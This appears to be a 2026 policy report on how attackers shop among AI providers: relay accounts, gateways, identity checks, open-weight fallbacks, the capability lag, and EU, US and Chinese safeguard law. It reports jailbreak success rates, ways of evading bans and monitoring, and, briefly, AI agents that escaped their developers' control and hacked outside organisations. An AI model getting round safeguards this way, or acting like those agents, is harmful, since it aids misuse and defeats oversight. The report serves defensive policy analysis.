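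In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account opened from a randomly generated email address turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it, because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The customer's other requests would have helped Anthropic judge whether the work was worrying, but the account's history mixed them with those of everyone else who had used the relay.

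Attackers can also keep each account's volume low by spreading requests across many accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 a day per account. A per-account limit would have to be fairly strict to stop that, and it would also affect businesses that run automated software.

Some intermediaries also leave the provider without records. The chikungunya platform sent requests through a service with zero data retention, which left no stored content to examine later. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

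Pooling accounts also makes bans less precise. In the hypothetical pool, closing one account slightly inconveniences all 20 customers and removes only a fiftieth of the attacker's access. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group. This takes more investigation than closing accounts one by one, and a mistake affects more people.

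### One gateway to many models

UNC5673's shared pool was a gateway, software that accepts requests in one format and passes them to any of several models. Many legitimate businesses use gateways to compare prices or to keep working when one service fails.

Gateways also make switching easier for attackers. An attacker who has built software around one model can switch to another by changing a setting, without adapting the software. In the choice model, the access cost of every model after the first falls almost to zero. The gateway can even switch models automatically, as the chikungunya platform did.

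If a user reaches AI models through a gateway, a ban cuts off one model but leaves the others available. A gateway often stores keys for several providers, so a single theft can give an attacker access to several providers at once. In late March 2026, criminals claimed to have compromised a widely used gateway package, and Google's investigators warned that this could expose many customers' AI keys.

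But a gateway that serves many attackers also makes them easier to find. A provider that recognises the gateway's traffic can examine every account behind it at once, and other providers can do the same if they are told. Anthropic and its partners took down the relay networks behind the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator returned within days, which shows how quickly someone can replace such networks.

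### Countermeasures and what they cost

Google recommends that providers use network data to identify traffic from these gateways. These checks are the least intrusive option because ordinary users don't have to do anything. But the results are uncertain, since law-abiding people also disguise their location for privacy, and whole offices can share one internet address. A network signal is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to close it.

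Payment checks are also cheap to get past. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company will block users whose payment method comes from outside its list of supported places. This can exclude a Russian student in Berlin who has only a Russian card but let through a criminal with a stolen German one. Anthropic seems less strict. 袁 (2026) reports in *Claude封号简史* that Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, a Chinese card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region. A minimum deposit like the one Gleave suggested would work wherever the card was issued.

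Identity checks raise the cost of a pool of accounts much more than the cost of a single account. If a false identity that passes the check costs $20 (an invented figure), a reseller with 5,000 accounts would have to spend $100,000, and spend it again after a mass ban, while an honest customer needs only a passport and a few minutes. Anthropic began such checks in April 2026. It can require one when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It also asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number.

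An identity check verifies only the person who takes it, and others may use the account later. A reseller could pay someone to verify an account and then rent it out. The criminal who attacked the AI vendors had also automated passing identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and saved the resulting accounts for later. Identity checks also don't stop a thief from using the key of a customer who passed honestly.

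TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users objected because they feared Anthropic would store their identity documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic replies that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal obligations, and never to train models. Persona, a specialist firm, holds the photographs, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. These commitments address the worry about training, but the documents are still stored, and Anthropic will disclose them when the law requires it. Users also couldn't change their faces if the photographs leaked, as they could a password.

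Others objected that the checks shut out people who were following the rules. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders who lost their accounts after verification, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. An earlier version of its help page listed opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, which could affect someone who signed up before emigrating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some Chinese passport holders kept their accounts, while one passed a check on 31 October and lost access after a second on 12 November. Anthropic's published rules concern where people are and who owns their company, not their citizenship. Without an explanation, a user who loses an account can't tell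 which rule they broke or whether the system made a mistake.

Providers can also restrict resale. OpenAI may suspend customers who offer access in unsupported countries, as well as those who use it there. A provider could go further and require resellers to use the end-user codes that OpenAI recommends. The provider would still need other ways to find dishonest resellers, who could invent the codes, and honest resellers' customers would lose some privacy.

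Under vetted access, a provider reserves its riskiest abilities for people it has checked, instead of searching for attackers among all users. Anthropic does this with its cybersecurity scheme and now argues that advanced biology abilities are also safe to offer only to trusted users. It reached this view after finding two researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to either painkillers or poisons. Its filters had let most of the requests through by design, and filters can't reliably determine from the text alone which result a user wants.

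Vetting favours people with recognised employers. A skilled independent security researcher may lack the paperwork, and one in Ethiopia can't use Claude at all under Anthropic's rules. Providers can reduce this problem by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, but someone has to assess it. Vetted access also attracts thieves. Anthropic observed groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access schemes, so every approved organisation has to protect its accounts as well as behave responsibly.

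### What the bans have achieved

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to 袁's article. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage shows how many bans were mistaken, because automated networks, which account for an unknown share of the bans, have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users may give up or open another account. One user in China at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid notice. He lost an account after more than a year because the system classified him as under 18.

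The number of bans is also a poor measure of how much misuse they prevented. If a program can open a new account in minutes, a provider may ban millions of accounts while the same people keep using its models. Anthropic's share prospectus gives a better idea of how much activity occurs before detection. 袁 reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure income from attackers or from China. It does show that enforcement is expensive for the provider, which loses paying customers when it bans them.

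Researchers compared attacks before and after police closed attack-for-hire sites, but no published study does the same for misuse and the identity checks. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had not said by 12 November how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result. Evidence from individual cases is mixed: Alibaba had a second pool ready and the chikungunya operator soon returned, but the criminal looking for an unreleased model never reached it. The controls seem to work best when they protect a small number of accounts with special access and worst when anyone can open a replacement account.

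Regional restrictions may help attackers hide. When a provider excludes a whole country, ordinary students and programmers there buy access from the same resellers as criminals and state hackers. Their money supports the resellers, and their requests make the attackers' requests harder to spot. In a 30-day review of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Admitting such users openly would make them easier to tell apart from attackers, but it would also give companies that Anthropic regards as a security risk easier access to its models, which the restrictions are meant to prevent.

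## Downloadable models and criminal AI services as the fallback

Identity checks, monitoring and bans don't affect someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers. In the choice model, an open-weight model is an option that no provider can make harder to use once the weights are public. An attacker can fall back on the best open-weight model however strict hosted services become, so that model limits what their safeguards can achieve.

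### Flaws that nobody can recall

When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can add a filter or retrain the model, and every user gets the change at once. The provider can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

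Honest users also value downloaded models, because no company can change or withdraw them and the users' data never has to leave their own machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

A downloaded model's refusals can look much stronger than they are. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. FAR.AI tested it on DeepSeek's own hosted service, the one place where the company could still add filters. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the testers tried to get past the refusals, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and the model lost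 almost none of its ability. It also still had a publicly known weakness of the previous DeepSeek model.

Anthropic found something similar in GLM-5.3, the model in which Zhipu had tried to copy American models' cybersecurity skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its result is close to FAR.AI's for DeepSeek.

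Part of the difference comes from comparing a model alone with a model behind filters. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. On published safety tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 94 out of 100 and Claude 95. When an AI agent adapted its attacks to each model's weaknesses, Kimi's score fell to 58 and Claude's to 90. The study suggests that Anthropic's outer safeguards explain most of the gap, though it did not test that explanation. The adaptive scores are rough at best because they rest on only about 60 attempts per model.

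### Running a model on the victim's computers

In September 2026, Google reported that suspected Chinese hackers had installed open-weight models inside cloud systems they had already broken into, which let them run AI without a provider or hardware of their own. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes this as suspected activity by UNC6508, Google's label for a China-linked group that spies on academic, medical and military research institutions.

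By running AI on compromised networks, the hackers gained free computing power, and no commercial AI provider could see their requests. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) points out that detection then depended more on the victim's own security controls. The victim might notice unexplained processor use or a larger bill. But research institutions run so many heavy computing jobs that one more is easy to miss, and in earlier intrusions UNC6508 had stayed in some networks for over a year.

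The finding shows that a state-linked group considers a privately run model worth the trouble, but not that a commercial provider's safeguards had driven the group away. The hackers also seem to have still been learning. Google's report, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, says that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools".

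### Why many criminals still use commercial models

Ordinary criminals have found self-hosting disappointing. In a digest covering January and February 2026, the security company Check Point described forum users who had installed open-weight models to avoid moderation and bans. They complained that the hardware cost between $5,000 and more than $50,000, and that the models made up answers and could take in only a limited amount of text. Even experienced sellers of hacking tools called self-hosting "more of a burden than something productive". Many forum users instead compared the restrictions at different commercial providers and traded advice on keeping their accounts. These exchanges are direct evidence that criminals discuss shopping around among providers, but they do not show how often it works.

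The most capable criminals in Check Point's research also used commercial tools. One developer used a commercial AI coding product to write 88,000 lines of malware in under a week, which would normally take about 30 weeks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations, including the attack on the Mexican government, that relied on Claude's coding agent for weeks at a time. Another operation compromised more than 900 systems and used Claude through the ordinary developer interface to improve its scanning software. Investigators found no sign of a jailbreak in that case, so better resistance to jailbreaks might not have stopped it.

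Some criminal AI services claim to be independent of commercial providers but still depend on them. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums, promised buyers a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it. A ban by one of these providers could disrupt the service for all Xanthorox customers. Google also found that criminals generally struggle to develop their own models. Check Point notes that earlier "dark" chatbots, sold to criminals as free of restrictions, mostly failed to deliver what they promised.

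Other services combine open-weight and proprietary models. Check Point Research describes a phishing service that searched stolen mailboxes for payment details and drafted fraudulent emails in the victim's style. Its operators used open-weight models on another company's servers for this work, and an OpenAI model only for translation, which looked innocent. Check Point Research concluded that they had kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI's closer monitoring. The operators seem to have chosen models partly by their safeguards, and their customers benefited without comparing providers themselves. But the company hosting the open-weight models could have monitored the requests and closed the account.

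These cases probably overstate how much criminals rely on commercial models. Check Point Research acknowledges that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring. A careful criminal with a private model would not be discovered in either way.

The complaints about weak local models are also from early 2026, before the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and price is becoming less of an obstacle. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. However, those prices are for a hosted service, so attackers would again need an account with a provider. Running the largest models privately remains difficult. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class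 of models with 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, more than 18 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. States can afford that much hardware and criminals can steal it, but most people who write scam emails couldn't get it or wouldn't bother.

### How far downloadable models lag

If closed models become hard enough to misuse, a determined attacker has to wait until an equally capable model is available to download. Researchers estimate the wait by finding when closed models first reached the best open-weight model's current level.

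Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index of overall ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By the time of Raschka's calculation on 3 December, 93 days had passed, but the 64-day gap matters more to defenders because that is how long an attacker would have waited for this level of ability. Other measures of general ability give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.

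The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) imply in *The Epoch Brief* that this gap is measured back from October. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, so the wait for a downloadable model that capable was probably closer to five months.

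AISI's tests suggest a similar lag. In July, AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the lag was broadly unchanged. The Claude model in that comparison came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, again about five months apart.

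For the December test, AISI built simulated corporate networks and asked the models to break into them. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, and ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results leave little doubt that their hacking abilities are comparable. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

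All these estimates start from a closed model's public or limited release. Developers may have had private models with the same ability earlier, as Raschka notes, and could use the time before release to warn defenders.

### What defenders could do between January and July

Suppose that in January a closed model gains the ability to find a serious kind of software flaw that earlier models missed. If downloadable models lag by six to seven months, one can do the same in July or August. If every provider of comparable closed models prevents misuse of the new ability, attackers have to wait until then. If one provider doesn't, they wait only until that provider's model gains the ability, which might take a few weeks. Common safeguards on closed models can therefore delay attackers by at most the length of the lag, and by less if some get around the safeguards with stolen keys or a new jailbreak.

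In January, the developer would give the model to software makers and other trusted defenders, who would start searching their own code for flaws. They would write and test fixes as they went, and users would install the updates through the spring. Organisations that can't update some of their machines could disconnect them or watch them more closely. From July, everyone would have to assume that attackers could search for the same flaws.

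A flaw is safely closed only if users install the fix before the downloadable model arrives. So the time in which defenders can usefully search is shorter than the gap:

useful search time = gap − time from finding a flaw to installing the fix

The table applies this to gaps of 93 days (Raschka's figure for early December), six months and seven months. The repair times are invented.

| Time from finding to installing | 93-day gap | Gap until 1 July (181 days) | Gap until 1 August (212 days) |
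|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63 days | 151 days | 182 days |
| 90 days | 3 days | 91 days | 122 days |
| 240 days | None | None | None |

If repairs take 90 days, a six-month gap gives defenders three months of useful searching, while a three-month gap gives them almost none. Speeding up repairs by 60 days helps as much as lengthening the gap by 60 days, and software makers can do it without restricting anyone's access to AI. The last row could represent a hospital that updates its equipment every eight months, which is too slow to install any fix before the gap ends.

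Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but it suggests that once such a model can be downloaded, even a few weeks between publishing a fix and delivering it can be dangerous.

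Something close to the January example happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it built 50 exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview built 56 in the same number of attempts. The number of vulnerabilities that users had patched by the time GLM-5.3 came out would be a better measure of what the delay achieved than the number defenders had found.

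### Whether the delay is worth its cost

The case for delaying attackers is strongest if the delay recurs with each new ability. Attackers who must rely on downloadable models would then always get abilities several months after defenders, who would already have searched the targeted software for flaws with the same or better models. Strong safeguards may also lengthen the delay. If the models that Zhipu copied instead of Claude Fable had been as well protected as Fable, GLM-5.3 might have come out later or been worse at hacking.

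The case against common standards is that downloadable models lag only briefly behind restricted ones, and the lag has shrunk since 2025, while the refusals and identity checks that honest users put up with every day are permanent. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. According to Uren, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already believed that nobody could keep powerful offensive AI out of malicious hands.

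According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, over a month after its weights came out, and took this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks could also mean that the head start worked, or that investigators couldn't tell which model attackers had used. Check Point found that AI leaves no trace in the malware it helps to write.

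Later that month, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger but saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. But one would expect a wave of disclosures whether defenders were using their time well or running out of it.

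The delay seems to help a lot against a new hacking ability when defenders have early access and can deliver fixes within weeks. It helps much less against scams and covert influence, because no software update protects the victim and models that are already downloadable write well enough. The six-month figure is no guide to biological weapons, because AISI and Epoch AI measured only cybersecurity.

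The burden can also fall over time. Strict blocks on a particular ability are most useful before a downloadable model has that ability. Afterwards, the blocks mainly affect honest users and the criminals who still prefer commercial services, so a provider could relax refusals while continuing to monitor those criminals. The provider would need to keep checking what downloadable models can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the closed models' late-2026 level sometime in 2027.

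### Safeguards that could survive a download

The gap would matter less if developers could build permanent safeguards into the weights. Refusal training is often easy to undo, and sometimes users can get past a refusal without undoing it. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when testers repeated the request.

Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains less by removing its refusals. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Six weeks later, AISI found that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks and refused none of the tasks, so no jailbreak was needed.

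Moonshot's cuts did not make Kimi harmless, though they may have weakened its hacking ability. When its weights came out, Kimi was about two months behind closed models overall and about five months behind in hacking. The cuts may have had little to do with that larger gap, because GLM-5.3 was also about five months behind in hacking, and Anthropic found no meaningful safeguards in it. Only a comparison of Kimi with and without the missing data could show how much the cuts achieved.

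This method is hard to apply to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. Much of an attacker's work is finding flaws, which a model must also do to fix them, so a developer can't remove the danger without making the model worse at a job that many customers want. The method may suit fields in which dangerous knowledge is more specialised, such as parts of biology, but someone with the weights and enough expertise could still train the model on what the developer left out. Researchers are also trying to make models resist such retraining. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

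Safeguards for an open-weight model are most dependable when they are applied before the weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for less than two weeks before it published the weights. A longer interval would give outside testers time to find weaknesses while the developer could still correct them, and would give defenders time to use the model first. A minimum standard for safeguards that covered open-weight developers would have to apply before publication, because no regulator could enforce it on the copies afterwards.

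## What present laws and agreements require of safeguards

Several governments now regulate the developers of powerful AI models, and companies have made voluntary promises. Whether these measures reduce provider shopping depends on which companies they cover, whether they set a level of protection or only require a plan, who checks compliance, and what happens to companies that fall short. A rule that sets a level might require a model to withstand a certain amount of attack, while a rule that only requires a plan lets each company choose its own level. Two companies can therefore both obey the second kind of rule even if one's model is much easier to misuse than the other's.

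| Instrument | Who is covered | Level or plan | Who checks | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | A plan, plus a general duty to resist attack | The company, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | Fines, required changes or recall |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers of the most advanced models | A plan the company must publish | State authorities, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines |
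| China's rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Minimum scores on refusal tests | The company and regulators | Warnings, orders to correct, or suspension |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | A plan | The company | Criticism |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group. It applies to foreign companies that put such models on the EU market, and publishing the weights does not exempt them. The duties fall mainly on the company that develops a model, so a cloud service or reseller that only passes on someone else's model usually has none of them.

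Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. It does not specify how hard a model must be to misuse.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing its Safety and Security chapter is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list.

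Under the chapter, a company first identifies the risks its model could create. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control. Ordinary fraud is not on this list. For each risk, the company defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. Before release, it tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess the risk again.

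The company therefore chooses both the tiers and the criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose one company requires strong filters once a model can guide a beginner through most of a cyberattack, and another requires them only once a model can carry out the whole attack alone. The same model could need strong filters at the first company but not at the second. Both companies would have followed the procedure, though the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could reject the second company's reasons.

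Other parts of the chapter come closer to specifying how strong safeguards must be. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The chapter also expects companies to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, so the standard should rise as the best safeguards improve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. It is the closest thing in European or American law to a minimum standard for safeguards. But it gives no figure for how much attack they must withstand, so the AI Office would have to decide when a model is too easy to jailbreak.

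The chapter also lets companies compare models, but the comparison does not require them to match a competitor. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one if it creates no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant capability tests, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer is then exempt from some duties for the new model, including outside evaluation before release. The comparison requires detailed knowledge of the older model, including its weights, so the developer will usually choose one of its own.

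A company does not have to follow the chapter's rules for protecting a model's weights if a more capable model is already available to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker one. The company must still consider safeguards against misuse by customers.

Companies do much of the checking themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must also have qualified outsiders assess a model, unless it is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. After release, the chapter requires them to give some independent researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

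The AI Office receives a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The report describes the model's safeguards and their limitations, and lists the topics on which it should refuse requests. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office can therefore compare competitors' policies and safeguards in more detail than outsiders can, although the chapter doesn't require it to rank them.

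A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and 3% of that is nearly $1 billion. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

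### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new complaint channels, including one for whistleblowers and one for businesses that build on someone else's model. Eight days later, detailed rules came into force on how companies must give the Commission access to their models and how it can impose fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

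The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

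He was responding to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

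The question about monitoring is relevant to misuse, but the investigations concern what the companies' own agents did. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts models used for research and development before release. That dispute would not arise over a jailbreak of a model already on sale, so the first investigations may reveal little about how the Commission would treat weak refusals.

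The Commission has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Still, FAR.AI, a nonprofit, compared four flagship models, so a unit of 36 should be able to run a similar test, but investigating a company and defending a decision in court would take far more work.

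### Three American state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the law the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

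A company that violates its own framework breaks the law, so its promises are enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise that safeguards will withstand a specific test is easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so a more careful company that makes the specific promise takes on more legal risk.

California's law concerns catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most scams, password thefts and covert influence campaigns fall far below that threshold. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes at its 2026 rate.

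In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. An attacker looking for weak safeguards might well choose such a model.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a legal limit on risk instead of a duty to publish a plan, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The final version dropped the ban. It also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

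Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought New York's law closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The two laws share a sentence of legislative intent. In that sentence of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature wants developers to disclose more but accepts that everyone's safety will also depend on how careful developers are. Both legislatures therefore let companies largely decide how careful to be.

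New York's law goes further than California's by requiring companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and by letting a new state office write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to make the requirements more specific without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a check that New York had removed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Auditors could examine things that outside testers can't, such as whether a company reviews suspicious accounts as it says it does. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework will find where the company broke its commitments,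 not whether those commitments were too weak to begin with.

### Federal action in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on safeguards for frontier models, and the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers.

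The federal government's most forceful action against a weak safeguard was the June 2026 order that restricted Claude Fable 5. The order relied on export controls rather than a safety law, and it showed that the government could make a company fix a jailbreak within weeks.

But the order set no standard for other companies. Two weeks after Fable returned, FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro much easier to jailbreak for cyberattacks. The government had acted against one known flaw without systematically comparing competing models.

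### China's rules and the harms they target

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that build on another firm's model, which European and American rules often don't cover. The measures don't apply to research or internal tools that the public can't use. Because they concern services within China, they offer little protection against someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model.

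These rules largely target political and social harms. Models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains violence, obscenity or false information. Other rules concern discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that finds someone using its service illegally must act against that user, for example by suspending the service, and report the matter.

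Under technical requirements issued in February 2024, a company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. These are the clearest numerical standards in any of the laws and agreements, and they limit over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

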